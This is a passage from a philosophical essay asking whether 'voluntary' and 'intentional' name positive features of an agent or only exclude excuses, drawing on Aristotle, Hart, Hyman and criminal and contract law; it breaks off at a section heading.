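# Whether "voluntary" and "intentional" name something in the agent or only rule out excuses

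## The question and the terms it needs

Philosophers and criminal lawyers disagree about what people add when they say that someone acted voluntarily or intentionally, rather than just that she acted. On the element view, each word names one or more positive features of the agent or the act, such as a mental state or a kind of control. On the exclusion view, the word only rules out a list of defeating conditions, which are facts that cancel a claim that would otherwise stand, such as that somebody forced her, that it was an accident, or that she mistook one thing for another. If the element view is right, anyone who says that a person or an artificial system acted intentionally needs to give some evidence that the feature is there. If the exclusion view is right, they must instead check for excuses, and they first need to know whether the person or system is the kind of thing that could have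 any.

A dinner guest knocks over a glass of red wine, and her host accuses her of having done it intentionally or, if he speaks more formally, voluntarily. She has at least four possible replies, and each answers a different part of the accusation.

She might say it was an accident, because she was reaching for the salt and her sleeve caught the stem of the glass. If so, she reached intentionally but didn't knock the glass over intentionally, since she neither aimed to do that nor saw it coming. "Voluntarily" also applies only to the reaching, because that was all she chose to do.

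Or she spilled the wine by mistake, because she tipped the glass as a joke, believing it was empty. She tipped the glass intentionally and voluntarily, but she can deny that she intentionally spilled the wine. The same movement of her hand was intentional under the description "tipping the glass" but not under the description "spilling the wine".

Suppose instead that another guest pushed her and her arm hit the glass. Neither word applies now, because knocking the glass over is hardly something she did. The philosopher Jay Wallace, whose account Sliwa examines in *The Power of Excuses*, says that someone who does a thing through a push or a muscular spasm "hasn't really acted at all".

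The case is different if the man beside her has threatened to break her brother's arm unless she tips the glass over. She knows what is in it and what will happen to the carpet, and she moves her hand in order to make that happen, so "intentionally" still applies. As Wallace puts it, she has not merely tipped the glass, she has tipped-it-rather-than-let-her-brother-suffer. If the threat rules out either word, it rules out "voluntarily", and only in one sense of that word.

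### Justification, excuse and exemption

People ordinarily call all four replies excuses, but they also use the word for some replies that work quite differently. The standard distinction between justifications and excuses comes from J. L. Austin's *A Plea for Excuses* (1956–7). Someone who offers a justification accepts responsibility for the act but denies that it was wrong, while someone who offers an excuse admits that the act was bad but denies full responsibility for it. The guest is justifying herself if she says "there was a wasp in it and you were about to drink", and making an excuse if she says that her sleeve caught the stem.

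Duff, in *Excuses, Moral and Legal*, restates the division in terms of reasons. A justified act is of a kind that people normally have good reason to avoid, but on this occasion something cancels or outweighs that reason. An excused act is one that the agent had conclusive reason not to do, though it would be unfair to condemn her for doing it. Duff leaves open whether a justification depends on the reasons for which the agent acted or only on the reasons there were. Suppose that the guest knocked the glass over through clumsiness and the wasp turned up in the puddle afterwards. Because she did not know about the wasp, she has no justification under the definition in John Gardner's *The Mark of Responsibility*, which requires a justified agent to have acted for at least one of the undefeated reasons in favour of the act.

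An exemption is a ground for not treating someone as a responsible agent at all. If the person who knocked over the glass was two years old, sleepwalking, or suffering from a severe mental disorder, the host has nobody to accuse. Gardner, in *The Gist of Excuses*, says that such people need no excuses, because an excuse is something one offers for conduct that makes sense in the light of reasons. He illustrates the difference with English homicide law of the 1990s, when he was writing. A woman who had killed her violent partner could have murder reduced to manslaughter by successfully pleading either provocation or diminished responsibility. To plead provocation, she had to show that her reaction was intelligible and met a proper standard of self-restraint. To plead diminished responsibility, she had to present the same reaction as the product of a condition and as having no rational explanation.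 Gardner thinks any self-respecting defendant would want to plead provocation, although the verdict would be the same.

This shows an ambiguity in the definition of an excuse. Austin wrote that people who make excuses do not accept full responsibility, or any. Gardner lists him among those who get this backwards, since people who offer an excuse present themselves as responsible agents with an account to give. The disagreement shrinks if, like Gardner and Duff, we distinguish being responsible in the sense of being answerable for an act from being liable to the blame or punishment that may follow. Someone who offers an excuse accepts that they are answerable but contests some or all of the liability, whereas someone who claims an exemption also denies being answerable.

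The boundaries of "excuse" are unclear. Baron, in *Excuses, Excuses*, notes that theorists have found it hard to agree on what separates justification from excuse, and Duff points out that "lawful excuse" in the Criminal Damage Act 1971 covers both. Duff counts the push as an excuse that removes the wrongdoing altogether, but Sliwa would not count it as an excuse. In her example, a murderer drugs someone unconscious, wraps that person's fingers round a gun and pulls the trigger. The unconscious person did not kill anyone, and so has nothing to excuse. "Defeating condition" is the safer term for the whole collection, since it covers the push whether Duff or Sliwa is right.

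### Four possible answers

Philosophers who want to say what a word means often look for necessary and sufficient conditions. A condition is necessary if the word cannot apply without it. Conditions are sufficient if the word applies whenever they hold. For example, the encyclopedia article *Responsibility, Moral and Legal* says that people regard someone as morally responsible for an outcome if and only if they believe that she brought it about and that she did so freely. Each of these two conditions is necessary, and together they are sufficient. The article adds that people with different moral outlooks will interpret "freely" differently, so a definition can have the right form and still leave most of what needs explaining unexplained.

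For "voluntarily" and "intentionally" there are four main candidates.

1. **One positive criterion.** A single feature is both necessary and sufficient. A long-lived proposal is an act of will that produces the bodily movement. John Hyman, in *Action, Knowledge, and Will* (2015), follows this idea from Descartes through the British empiricists to Bentham and Mill, and rejects it as far too simple, according to Dennis Patterson's 2017 review in *Jotwell*.

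2. **Several positive elements.** The word applies when a number of features come together, for example control over one's muscles, knowledge of the circumstances and an aim. A defender of this answer has to say whether every element is necessary or whether enough of them will do.

3. **A closed list of exclusions.** Hyman's own definition of "voluntary" is of this kind. An act is voluntary if and only if the agent does not do it out of ignorance or compulsion. The list has two entries and is complete.

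4. **An open list of exclusions.** Hart, in *Legal Responsibility and Excuses*, says that "voluntary action" is best understood as excluding the presence of the various excuses. He mentions unconsciousness, mistakes about consequences or about the things and people affected, threats, and some kinds of mental disease, and says that he does not mean the list to be complete.

A list is open in the sense that matters here only if nobody could finish it in advance. Hart's remark does not by itself show that the list is open in this sense, since he may have left it unfinished only to save space, and he sends the reader to the criminal law for the details. His better-known claim that action is a "defeasible" concept, one that applies when its usual conditions are met unless a defeating condition holds, gives more support to the view that the list is open.

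The difference matters in practice when a new case comes up. Suppose the guest tips the glass on a cue that a hypnotist planted the day before. Someone with Hyman's closed list must either show that this is a form of ignorance or compulsion, or accept that she acted voluntarily, whereas someone with an open list can add hypnosis to it.

The exclusion view can still offer definitions. Hyman's has the full "if and only if" form, though the conditions inside it are negative. Grammar doesn't settle which view a philosopher holds, because most of these conditions can be stated either positively or negatively. To say that the guest was not ignorant of the wine is to say that she knew about it. The disagreement is over whether the positive condition or the excuse comes first. Ignorance may defeat "voluntarily" because knowledge is part of what the word names, or knowledge may only look like a part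 because people accept ignorance as an excuse. The gap between the views can be narrow, as Hyman's wording shows. In one place he defines a voluntary act purely by what it excludes, and in another he calls it an act due to choice "as opposed to ignorance or compulsion", without making clear whether choice is a further ingredient or just a name for the absence of the other two.

Victor Tadros doubts that there is any general theory of excuses, but Sliwa thinks there is one. On her account, an excuse shows that the wrong did not come from the lack of a morally adequate intention about what to do at that moment. If she is right, excuses have more in common than they seem to, and there might be a single positive feature behind them. But Sliwa is explaining when blame is appropriate, and her excuses include tiredness and stress, which she thinks do not stop anyone from acting intentionally. A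 guest who snaps after a fourteen-hour shift and sweeps the glass off the table has an excuse of sorts, but she still swept it off intentionally. An exclusion view therefore has to specify which excuses rule out "voluntary" and which rule out "intentional".

### Meaning, truth and proof

This debate mixes three questions. The first is what "voluntary" or "intentional" means, that is, what a competent speaker says by calling an act voluntary or intentional. The second is what makes that description true on a given occasion. The third is who has to prove what, and to whom.

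"Voluntary" and "intentional" can be compared with "healthy". A doctor who calls a patient healthy may mean only that the patient has no disease, but what makes the statement true is that the heart, kidneys and other organs are working as they should. An insurer may require the patient to prove good health, or may assume it until there is evidence against it. Settling what the doctor means, what makes the statement true, or who has to prove it does not settle the other two.

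The same is true of the spilled wine. Someone could hold that "voluntarily" means only "without any of the usual excuses" and still accept that, when the guest acts voluntarily, facts about her knowledge and her control of her arm make this so. Conversely, discovering that certain mental states underlie every voluntary act would not show that the word names those states.

Proof causes the most trouble, because the law has elaborate rules about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Criminal Law* explains that in Anglo-American systems the prosecution must prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the defendant committed the crime, and the defendant can answer by denying the offence or by pleading a defence. Duff shows how this sorts the guest's replies. If the host had her prosecuted for criminal damage in English law, the offence would be damaging property intentionally or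 recklessly. Accident and blameless mistake are therefore denials of the offence, and the prosecution must rule them out by proving *mens rea*, the mental part of the crime. She has nothing to answer for until it does so. Duress is a defence, so it matters only once the prosecution has proved every element of the offence, and she must produce some evidence of the threat before the prosecution has to disprove it.

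At the dinner table, unlike in court, she owes an explanation simply because she spilled the wine. "My sleeve caught it" is that explanation, and it counts as an excuse there, though strictly it would not in court. Duff says that moral responsibility is typically strict although moral blame is not, meaning that people must answer for the harm they do even when they were not at fault.

Legislators can also shift the burden. Duff cites statutes, such as section 75 of the Sexual Offences Act 2003, that let a court presume part of an offence's mental element once the rest of the offence is proved, unless the defendant brings evidence against it. Such a rule settles who has to produce evidence without necessarily changing what the words for mental states mean.

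Hart treats difficulty of proof as a separate matter for a similar reason. He says it is fairly easy to show that someone had no control of her muscles, harder to show that she did not know a gun was loaded, and much harder to show that passion made her lose self-control. Courts are therefore more cautious about pleas of the last kind. Their caution concerns evidence, and a plea that is hard to verify may still be true.

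People commonly presume that an adult's act was voluntary until someone offers an excuse. It may be sound to infer from this rule about proof that "voluntary" means "no excuse", but the inference needs its own argument, because its conclusion is about meaning.

### Whether both words need the same answer

A robber shows a man a knife and asks for his money. The man takes out his wallet, counts the notes and hands them over. He does this intentionally, because he knows what he is doing and does it to avoid being stabbed. In one sense he also does it voluntarily, since he moves his own hand and chooses the lesser evil. In another sense he plainly does not, and this is the sense that matters if anyone later claims that the money was a gift.

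Courts have been drawn to both views. In *Hudson and Taylor*, a 1971 English perjury case, Lord Widgery said that duress is a defence when threats of death or serious injury have so overborne the will of the accused that the offence was no longer his voluntary act. Patterson's review contrasts this with what Hyman calls the revisionist position, that threats influence a choice without abolishing it and so leave the act voluntary. Hyman sees a danger that this position, taken to its limit, might leave the defence of duress with no justification.

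Hyman's own solution is to separate the two words. He argues that, contrary to the usual assumption, people can do something intentionally without doing it voluntarily, because voluntariness is an ethical notion rather than a psychological one. Whether someone had a real choice depends on how grave the threat was and how much he gave up by yielding. A man who hands over his wallet at knifepoint has no real choice, even though he is able to refuse, but he would have one if the threat were only a rude remark. If Hyman is right, a list of exclusions might be enough to define "voluntary", while "intentional" requires something in the agent's mind. A revisionist about duress has less reason to treat the two words differently.

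The words can also differ in the other direction, when an act is voluntary but may not be intentional. The guest reaches for the salt again, but this time she sees that her sleeve will knock over the glass. She reaches anyway because she cannot be bothered to ask. The spill is now a side effect, a result that she foresees but does not aim at, either as an end or as a means. Nobody compelled her and she was not ignorant, so on Hyman's definition she spilled the wine voluntarily. His definition does not settle whether she spilled it intentionally.

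## Aristotle on force and ignorance

The two exclusions in Hyman's definition, ignorance and compulsion, go back to Aristotle, who wrote in the *Nicomachean Ethics* in the fourth century BC that things are involuntary if they happen by force or through ignorance. He drew this distinction because people praise and blame voluntary acts and feelings but pardon, or even pity, involuntary ones, and because legislators need it to assign honours and punishments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* describes him as apparently the first to construct an explicit theory of that subject, although Schauber, in *Aristotle on Animals, Agency, and Voluntariness*, points out that his discussion contains no term that unequivocally means "moral responsibility". He used the words *hekousion* and *akousion*, which translators usually render as "voluntary" and "involuntary".

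### Force and the mixed cases

Aristotle defines an act as forced if its origin lies outside the person and the person contributes nothing, as when a wind or kidnappers carry someone off. Later in the *Nicomachean Ethics* he adds a case in which A takes hold of B's hand and strikes C with it. B does not act voluntarily, because the blow was not in B's power. The same is true of the dinner guest whose arm hit the glass when somebody pushed her.

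Hall, in *The Voluntary and the Involuntary in Aristotle's Nicomachean Ethics*, objects that "contributes nothing" is too strong, because whether a man being carried off helps, resists or goes along will affect how the others carry him. That is true, but Aristotle's definition is about where the movement starts, not how the man is carried. Müller (2015), in *Aristotle on Agency and Responsibility in the Eudemian Ethics*, offers a harder case, in which a dense crowd pushes a man called Balder down a street. Balder takes every step himself, but he doesn't want to go that way and cannot push back hard enough to stop. Müller counts this as force because none of Balder's own desires explains why he is walking. On this reading, someone who "contributes nothing" may still move his own legs, so long as he contributes no desire.

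Aristotle denies that attractive things force us to act just because they are outside us. He argues that if they did, every act would be forced, because people do everything for the sake of something pleasant or noble. He also finds it absurd to take credit for our noble acts while blaming pleasant objects for our shameful ones.

A captain who throws his cargo overboard in a storm is harder to classify. So is a man whom a tyrant orders to do something shameful while holding his parents and children hostage. Aristotle calls such acts mixed, but more like voluntary ones. He says we should judge an act at the moment the agent does it, and at that moment throwing the cargo is worth choosing, since any sensible captain would do it to save himself and his crew. The movement of the captain's limbs also originates in him, so it is in his power to throw the cargo or keep it. Considered apart from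 the storm, the act is perhaps involuntary, since no one would choose it for itself.

People sometimes praise those who endure something shameful for a great end, and blame those who endure it for a trivial one. They pardon a person who does wrong under pressure that "overstrains human nature". But Aristotle thinks we should die rather than do certain things, and he finds Alcmaeon's claim, in Euripides, that circumstances forced him to kill his mother absurd.

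It is unclear whether the person we pardon has acted voluntarily. His limbs move from within, as the captain's do, which suggests that he has, but Aristotle opened the chapter by pairing pardon with involuntary acts. De Boer (1956), in *Philosophical Notes on Responsibility*, takes the first side and holds that an agent acts voluntarily as long as he has alternatives and can prefer one to another. Aristotle leans towards the second side in Book 2 of the *Eudemian Ethics*. He first considers the view that people who act under threat of flogging or execution do so willingly, since they could endure the penalty instead. He then suggests that only what a person's nature can bear rests with him, and that someone who does wrong to escape a worse evil really acts unwillingly. The evil must be serious, however, and it would be ridiculous to plead compulsion after killing someone to avoid being caught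 in what seems to be a game of blind man's buff.

### Ignorance

Only ignorance of particulars makes an act involuntary. A man who does not know that stealing is wrong is simply wicked, and people blame him for it. The particulars are who is acting, what he is doing, what or whom he is acting on, with what instrument, to what end and in what manner. Nobody sane could be ignorant of all of these, Aristotle says, and nobody could fail to know who he himself is. His examples cover most of the rest:

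- People let something slip while talking, or don't know that it is a secret, as Aeschylus said of the mysteries.
- A man who only wants to show how a catapult works lets it off.
- Merope takes her son for an enemy.
- Someone thinks that a sharp spear has a button on its point, or that a stone is pumice.
- Someone gives a man a drink to save him and kills him.
- Someone sparring means only to touch his partner and wounds him.

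This list includes both accidents and mistakes, which the dinner guest would offer as different replies. Hall thinks Aristotle has confused them. The man with the catapult failed to do what he meant to do, but he didn't misidentify anything. Hall calls this ignorance of how to do something, as opposed to ignorance that something is the case. If Hall is right, Aristotle's account does not explain why we excuse accidents. But the man didn't know that he was about to fire the catapult, and the man sparring didn't know how hard he was hitting. Aristotle counts the act and its manner among the particulars, so he can treat both cases as ignorance of fact. Hall's objection is stronger when somebody sees an accident coming and cannot stop it. A driver skidding on ice may know what he is about to hit, and would have to plead force instead of ignorance.

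Aristotle says that a drunk man who doesn't know what he is doing acts in ignorance but not through ignorance, since the cause is the drink. He later mentions laws that doubled the penalties for drunken offenders, on the ground that they had the power not to get drunk and so the origin of their ignorance was in them. He says much the same about people whose ignorance comes from carelessness. We must therefore ask both what someone knew and whether any ignorance was his own doing. Aristotle answers the second question by asking where the ignorance originated and what was in the person's power.

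Aristotle says that someone who acts through ignorance acts involuntarily only if the act pains him and he regrets it. If he does not mind, he is merely "not voluntary". Suppose a guest tips a glass over a carpet as a joke, believing the glass is empty, and spills wine. She spilled it involuntarily if she is mortified, but neither voluntarily nor involuntarily if she is pleased.

This extra class is compatible with an exclusion account of "voluntary", since ignorance rules that word out whether or not the guest minds. But "involuntary" requires something positive, namely distress. It is odd that her later feelings should affect how we classify her act, especially as Aristotle wants us to judge acts at the moment of action. De Boer treats regret as a sign, and suggests that if someone takes satisfaction in a deed, it exhibits their character or comes from a motive. This fits the guest badly,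 because she cannot have had a motive for spilling wine she did not know was there.

### Does the positive summary add anything?

Once he has dealt with force and ignorance, Aristotle turns to the voluntary itself. In the lines that scholars cite as 1111a22–24, he says that since what happens by force or through ignorance is involuntary, the voluntary would seem to be that whose origin is in the agent himself, when he knows the particular circumstances of the action. This looks like a positive definition. The argument that it isn't one goes like this:

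1. Aristotle defines the involuntary first, as what happens by force or through ignorance, and spends nearly all of the chapter on these two conditions.
2. He presents his summary as a consequence of what he has said about the involuntary.
3. To say that the origin is in the agent is to deny that it is outside him, and so to deny force. To say that he knows the particulars is to deny ignorance.
4. Therefore, to call an act voluntary is only to say that it happened neither by force nor through ignorance.

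De Boer reads Aristotle in this way, calling the discussion "almost entirely negative". He doubts that anyone could complete the list of kinds of ignorance that excuse, and links this reading to Hart's claim that action is a defeasible concept. Hall states the same reading as a definition: an action or feeling is voluntary if and only if it occurs neither under compulsion nor owing to ignorance. He presents this as the first of several criteria he finds in Aristotle, then criticises it.

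The weak point is premise 3, because the equivalence also holds in the other direction. If "the origin is inside" means the same as "not forced", then "forced" means the same as "the origin is not inside", and nothing yet shows which of the two comes first. The positive reading starts from there:

1. Aristotle defines force by where a movement originates, so nobody can recognise force without some idea of what it is for a movement to originate in the agent.
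2. Force and ignorance matter because each shows that the agent did not cause what happened in the right way.
3. If voluntariness were only the absence of force and ignorance, then whatever a person did or underwent knowingly and without being forced would be voluntary.
4. Some of these things are not voluntary.
5. Therefore, "voluntary" names a positive relation between an agent and an act, and force and ignorance are two ways in which that relation can fail to hold.

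On Müller's reading of Aristotle, an act is voluntary if the agent, as the individual she is, causes it. Liu (2024), in *Particular Desire in Aristotle's 'Voluntary'*, concedes that Aristotle gives no sufficiently precise positive definition, but argues that he implicitly defines a voluntary action as one that originates in the agent's desire for that action's end. Other scholars whom Müller discusses also give the agent a positive causal role, but disagree about how it relates to moral responsibility. Susan Sauvé Meyer thinks Aristotle is describing the causal status that moral responsibility presupposes, while Jean Roberts and John Cooper think his theory is about causes and not about moral responsibility in any later sense.

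### Growing old

Book V of the *Nicomachean Ethics* provides the example that premise 4 of the positive reading needs. Aristotle says that we knowingly perform and undergo many natural processes, such as growing old and dying, that are neither voluntary nor involuntary. A woman of seventy knows that she is ageing, and nobody is forcing her to. If "voluntary" meant only "neither by force nor through ignorance", she would be ageing voluntarily.

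But the example is also a problem for the positive summary in Book III. Ageing starts inside the person who ages, and she knows the particulars, so by that summary she still ages voluntarily. Anton, in *Sculpting Character*, uses difficult examples to argue that the two criteria traditionally found in Aristotle are not sufficient, and that he needs a third, that the act be *eph' hēmin*, or "up to us". Aristotle includes something like this in Book V, where he defines the voluntary as what is in a person's own power and what he does with knowledge.

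Positive readers disagree about what makes something up to us. Müller gives the example of digesting an apple, which originates in us because of our nature and not because of who we are as individuals. The same reasoning would cover the woman's ageing. On Liu's definition, ageing is not voluntary because nobody ages out of a desire to. Anton requires that the agent could have acted differently, at least in theory. Müller thinks this requirement brings in a concern with freedom that Aristotle did not have. On his reading, an act is up to someone if it would not have happened without the motivation she had.

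One obvious reply for a defender of the exclusion reading is to add "by nature" to the list beside force and ignorance. Aristotle gives this some support in the *Eudemian Ethics*, where he says that we do not praise or blame people for what they have from necessity, fortune or nature. But the defender then has to explain why these items belong on one list, and the natural answer is that in each case what happened was not up to the agent.

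The other reply is that the question of voluntariness arises only for actions and feelings, as in Hall's version of the definition, and that growing old is neither. This deals with the example, but it relies on an account of action, which may itself include the positive element. The reply also fits awkwardly with Aristotle's remark that we perform some natural processes as well as undergo them.

The passage seems inconsistent, so it can support only limited conclusions. Aristotle says that whatever is not in the agent's power is involuntary, which should make ageing involuntary, but in the same sentence he says that ageing is neither voluntary nor involuntary. Even so, the passage is strong evidence against the claim that the absence of force and ignorance is enough to make something voluntary. The exclusion reading is more accurate as a description of how Aristotle explains the word "voluntary",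 since he approaches it through its opposites.

### The search in the *Eudemian Ethics*

In the *Eudemian Ethics* Aristotle instead looks for a positive criterion from the start. He suggests that voluntary acts must conform with desire, choice or thought. He divides desire into appetite for what is pleasant, spirit (the passion involved in anger) and wish for what one thinks good, and then tries to eliminate the candidates one by one.

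Aristotle rejects defining voluntary acts as those that follow appetite. On that definition, someone who resists his appetite for a third drink would refuse it involuntarily. But such self-control makes people act more justly, and Aristotle takes just acts to be voluntary. He rejects defining the voluntary by spirit for the same reason.

Aristotle rejects defining the voluntary as what follows wish, because people sometimes lose control. Someone who takes a drink while thinking it bad to do so is not doing what he wishes. If only acts that follow wish were voluntary, he would not be doing wrong voluntarily, and he would become more just by losing control. Aristotle also rejects defining the voluntary by choice, because people do some voluntary things suddenly and nobody chooses suddenly, which leaves thought as the remaining candidate.

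Müller notices a gap in this argument. Aristotle shows that no single kind of desire is present in every voluntary act, but each act might still need a desire of some kind. Müller thinks Aristotle has to reject this suggestion as it stands, because some desires in us belong to human nature and not to us as individuals. Liu's definition is a more careful version of the suggestion, since it requires a desire for the end of the particular action.

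Aristotle then digresses to discuss force, which he now says must come from outside a thing and go against an impulse within it. A stone moves by force when someone throws it upwards but not when it falls, yet nobody says that it falls voluntarily, so the absence of force is not enough to make a movement voluntary. The stone is a weaker counterexample than ageing, however, because a stone knows nothing, and someone who thinks "voluntary" only rules out excuses can say that ignorance keeps its fall from being voluntary.

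Aristotle's final definition of the voluntary involves more than thought. An act is voluntary if the agent does not do it in ignorance, does it through his own agency, and has the power not to do it. The first condition is an exclusion, and the other two are positive. Zanuzzi (2007), in *A Definição do Voluntário na Ethica Eudemia II.9*, asks whether the three are independent. Earlier in Book II of the *Eudemian Ethics*, Aristotle implies that an agent causes every act that depends on him, and that every act he causes is voluntary. If so, the condition about power should be sufficient alone. If someone could meet that condition while acting in ignorance, the definition would conflict with the earlier chapter.

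Someone who thinks Aristotle defines the voluntary only by exclusion can point out that he reaches even this definition by describing acts done through ignorance and then calling the voluntary their opposite. But he probably would not have tested desire, choice and thought if he had believed that nothing positive makes an act voluntary.

### Children and animals

Aristotle says that children and animals act voluntarily. He uses this in the *Nicomachean Ethics* to argue against people who call acts done from anger or appetite involuntary. If they were right, he says, no child or animal would ever act voluntarily, and he assumes his readers will find this unacceptable.

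Force and ignorance can apply to creatures that have no use for excuses, which is awkward for anyone who thinks that "voluntary" rules out excuses in particular. A toddler is exempt rather than excused, and nobody asks a dog for an excuse. Yet a dog may trot beside its owner or its owner may drag it, and in the dark it may bite him because it mistakes him for a burglar. So the relevance of force and ignorance cannot depend on their being excuses. A causal explanation works better, because in both cases something other than what the dog was after accounts for the result.

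Hall, by contrast, argues that creatures without foresight, including non-human animals, cannot act involuntarily through ignorance and so cannot act voluntarily either. This is hard to reconcile with the text, since Aristotle says explicitly that the lower animals share in voluntary action.

The *Eudemian Ethics* is less clear, because Aristotle says there that we do not speak of a child or a wild animal as acting. David Charles has taken this to restrict voluntariness to human beings. Müller replies that Aristotle denies only that animals act in a strict sense that requires reasoning. Müller thinks animals can still do things voluntarily when they follow impulses they acquired as individuals, but not when they follow instincts shared by the whole species. A baby's grasping reflex would then not be voluntary, although a habit it learned later could be. The distinction between acquired and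 fixed impulses is largely Müller's own reconstruction, but it has the advantage of treating instinct the same way as ageing.

If animals act voluntarily, and voluntary acts attract praise and blame, it seems we may blame a dog. Schauber opens with another scholar's remark that Aristotle has no obvious reason not to hold a dog responsible for biting. Müller accepts a mild version of this. We can judge how well an animal or a child does what it is trying to do, and praise or blame it to encourage or discourage similar behaviour. We can also blame adults for having become the kind of people who do such things.

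### Choice, and the word "intentional"

Children and animals lack *prohairesis*, which translators render as "choice" or "decision". Aristotle defines it as deliberate desire for things in our own power. A doctor, for example, takes the end of healing for granted and works backwards through the means until he reaches something he can do himself, and he chooses that. Aristotle distinguishes choice from appetite and anger, which animals also have, and from wish, since people can wish for impossible things such as immortality but can't choose them. He also denies that choice is a kind of opinion, because opinions are true or false, whereas choices are good or bad.

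Everything we choose is voluntary, but many voluntary acts are not chosen, including whatever we do on the spur of the moment. The difference affects how we judge people. In Book V Aristotle says someone who knowingly injures another without deliberation, for example in anger, commits an act of injustice without being an unjust person. Someone who does it from choice is unjust and vicious.

Neither term matches "intentional". Müller reports that some scholars have proposed "intentional" as a translation of *hekousion*, but without general approval. One difficulty is that *hekousion* covers things that nobody aims at. Aristotle imagines a man who makes himself ill by living without self-control and disobeying his doctors. He is ill voluntarily, because he could once have stayed well, but he did not become ill intentionally. If the *Eudemian Ethics* is right about threats, an act can also be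 intentional without being voluntary. On its account, a person who obeys to escape an evil that his nature cannot bear acts unwillingly, yet he knows what he is doing and does it for a purpose.

*Prohairesis* (choice) is too narrow to match "intentional". Someone who takes a chip from a friend's plate on impulse does it intentionally, though he hasn't deliberated. So does someone who takes a third drink after resolving not to, and Aristotle says that such a person acts with appetite and not with choice. His account of force and ignorance is about *hekousion* (voluntary). Even if De Boer were right that Aristotle explains that word purely by exclusion, it would not follow that "intentional" works the same way.

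## Hart on action as a defeasible concept

The Oxford legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart applied the exclusion view to much more than the word "voluntary". In *The Ascription of Responsibility and Rights* (1949), he argued that the mental element in crime, and even the idea of a human action, depends on a list of defences rather than on one positive feature of the agent's mind. He later disowned the essay in response to critics, but Loui (1995), in *Hart's Critics on Defeasible Concepts and Ascriptivism*, credits it with perhaps the first clear statement of defeasibility.

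Hart borrowed the word "defeasible" from property law, where lawyers apply it to an interest in property that will end if certain things happen but otherwise stays intact. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. A legal concept such as contract has positive conditions, but meeting them is not always enough, because a defence may still defeat the claim that there is a contract.
2. The defences to contract are too varied to show that one thing, such as full and free consent, is missing whenever a defence succeeds.
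3. The mental element in crime works in the same way. To say that it was present is to say that none of the recognised defences succeeded.
4. "He did it" resembles a legal claim. What onlookers saw his body do supports the claim unless a defence defeats it.
5. The defences to "he did it" are too varied to be signs that one psychological element was absent.
6. Therefore, no psychological element turns a bodily movement into an action, and nobody can define action by necessary and sufficient conditions.

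### Contract

Hart imagines a student of English contract law who learns that a contract requires at least two parties, an offer by one and acceptance by the other, consideration (something of value that each side gives or promises in return), and sometimes a written memorandum. But the student must still learn "what can follow on the word 'unless'".

Suppose a patient agrees to sell her piano to her doctor for £200. He made an offer, she accepted it, and each promised the other something of value, so the positive conditions for a contract hold. She may still escape the sale if the doctor lied about who made the piano, threatened her, or exploited her trust in him. In a dispute she could deny that she agreed, or admit that she did and plead one of these defences.

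The word "unless" does not by itself show that "contract" has no definition. A man is a bachelor unless he is married, and "unmarried man" still defines "bachelor". If the defences to contract formed a complete list, a lawyer could write the absence of each one into the definition. Hart says that the word "negative" has the wrong implications for what he has in mind, but his argument also requires that the list can't be completed. He bases this on how judges use precedent. Li (2020) explains in *The Influence of Linguistic Philosophy on Analytical Jurisprudence* that judges decide whether a new agreement is a contract by comparing it with past cases, so anyone who explains the concept by listing those cases has to end with "etcetera".

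Hart sorts the defences to contract into six groups:

- Some concern what the person knew, such as fraudulent or innocent misrepresentation and, for insurance and a few other contracts, failure to disclose important facts.
- Duress and undue influence concern the person's will.
- Insanity and drunkenness may affect both knowledge and will.
- Some depend on public policy, as when a contract has an immoral purpose, restrains trade unreasonably or tends to pervert the course of justice.
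- An unexpected event, such as the outbreak of war, may make the contract impossible to perform.
- The claimant may have waited too long to sue.

Legal writers sometimes sum up the requirement behind such defences by saying that consent must be true, full and free. Hart accepts this phrase as an abbreviation, but denies that it names an ingredient whose absence the defences prove. Similarly, chess players can draw a game by stalemate, by agreement or by repeating a position. Stalemate is one way of drawing, not evidence of some further condition that makes the game a draw. Hart thinks undue influence is related to "no true consent" in the same way. He adds that someone who attacks a contract in court must plead a specific defence, and cannot just plead that her consent was not true.

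Hart is clearly right about the list as a whole, because both parties may have fully consented to a contract that war then makes impossible to perform. But someone who defends the idea of full and free consent need only claim that it explains the first three groups, which have much more in common.

Saintier (2015), in *Defects of consent in English law*, observes that English law treats voluntary and free consent as essential to a contract, yet protects people against defective consent piecemeal and without a unified theory. We would expect this if Hart were right, but the history of the courts could also explain it. The protections grew up partly in common law and partly in equity, which separate courts once administered, and those courts could have produced a patchwork even if they were all protecting the same thing.

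It is also unclear how far an argument can rely on the distinction between positive conditions and defences. Dyson, Goudkamp and Wilmot-Smith say in *Thinking in Terms of Contract Defences?* that contract lawyers seem relatively unaccustomed to thinking in terms of defences. Leading texts in other areas of private law give defences a prominent place, but *Chitty on Contracts* does not. This may only reflect how textbook writers arrange their chapters, since duress makes a contract open to challenge whichever heading it appears under. But a lawyer free to rearrange the rules could also list free consent as a positive condition and treat duress as one way of failing to meet it.

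### The guilty mind

Under a Latin maxim of criminal law, an act is not guilty unless the mind is guilty. Some theorists take the guilty mind to be a single element, intention, while others divide it into foresight and voluntariness. Hart thinks both groups impose a false unity on a mixed set of defences, which includes mistake, accident, duress, provocation, insanity and infancy. He sees these defences as the grounds on which courts reject or reduce an allegation of responsibility, not as evidence that a mental element was missing. On his view, the maxim means only that courts admit such defences.

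De Boer, summarising this argument, says that a court needs less information to convict someone than to establish that they had a particular mental state. This seems wrong for criminal damage and other offences whose definitions include a mental state, since the prosecution has to prove that state. Hart could reply that proving intention just means ruling out accident and mistake, but he would then be relying on a much shorter list of excuses than the one he started with.

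Provocation shows why the length of the list matters. Suppose a man loses his temper at an insult and kills the person who insulted him, knowing what he is doing and meaning to do it. In a note to *Legal Responsibility and Excuses* (1958), Hart records that English judges had disagreed about whether someone who killed intentionally could also have lost self-control. If he could, provocation does not show that he lacked intention. That helps Hart against theorists who think every defence shows a lack of intention. But it also means that "intentional" does not rule out provocation, since the man killed intentionally and still has the defence.

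Hart thinks "voluntary" serves to exclude a mixed range of cases, such as physical compulsion, threats, accidents and mistakes, and he cites Book III of the *Nicomachean Ethics* as showing this. He thinks theorists find it easy to believe in a mental element because they take the word to name something positive.

Aristotle supports Hart only in part. He groups the exclusions under just two headings, force and ignorance, whereas Hart's argument depends on their variety. Hart also counts threats among the exclusions, though Book III treats acts done under threat as more voluntary than not. Hart's remark about Aristotle is brief, and he does not expand on it in the 1958 essay, where he discusses Plato instead. Plato thought that asking who was responsible for a past crime was useful only if it helped to cure the criminal.

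### Smith hits a woman

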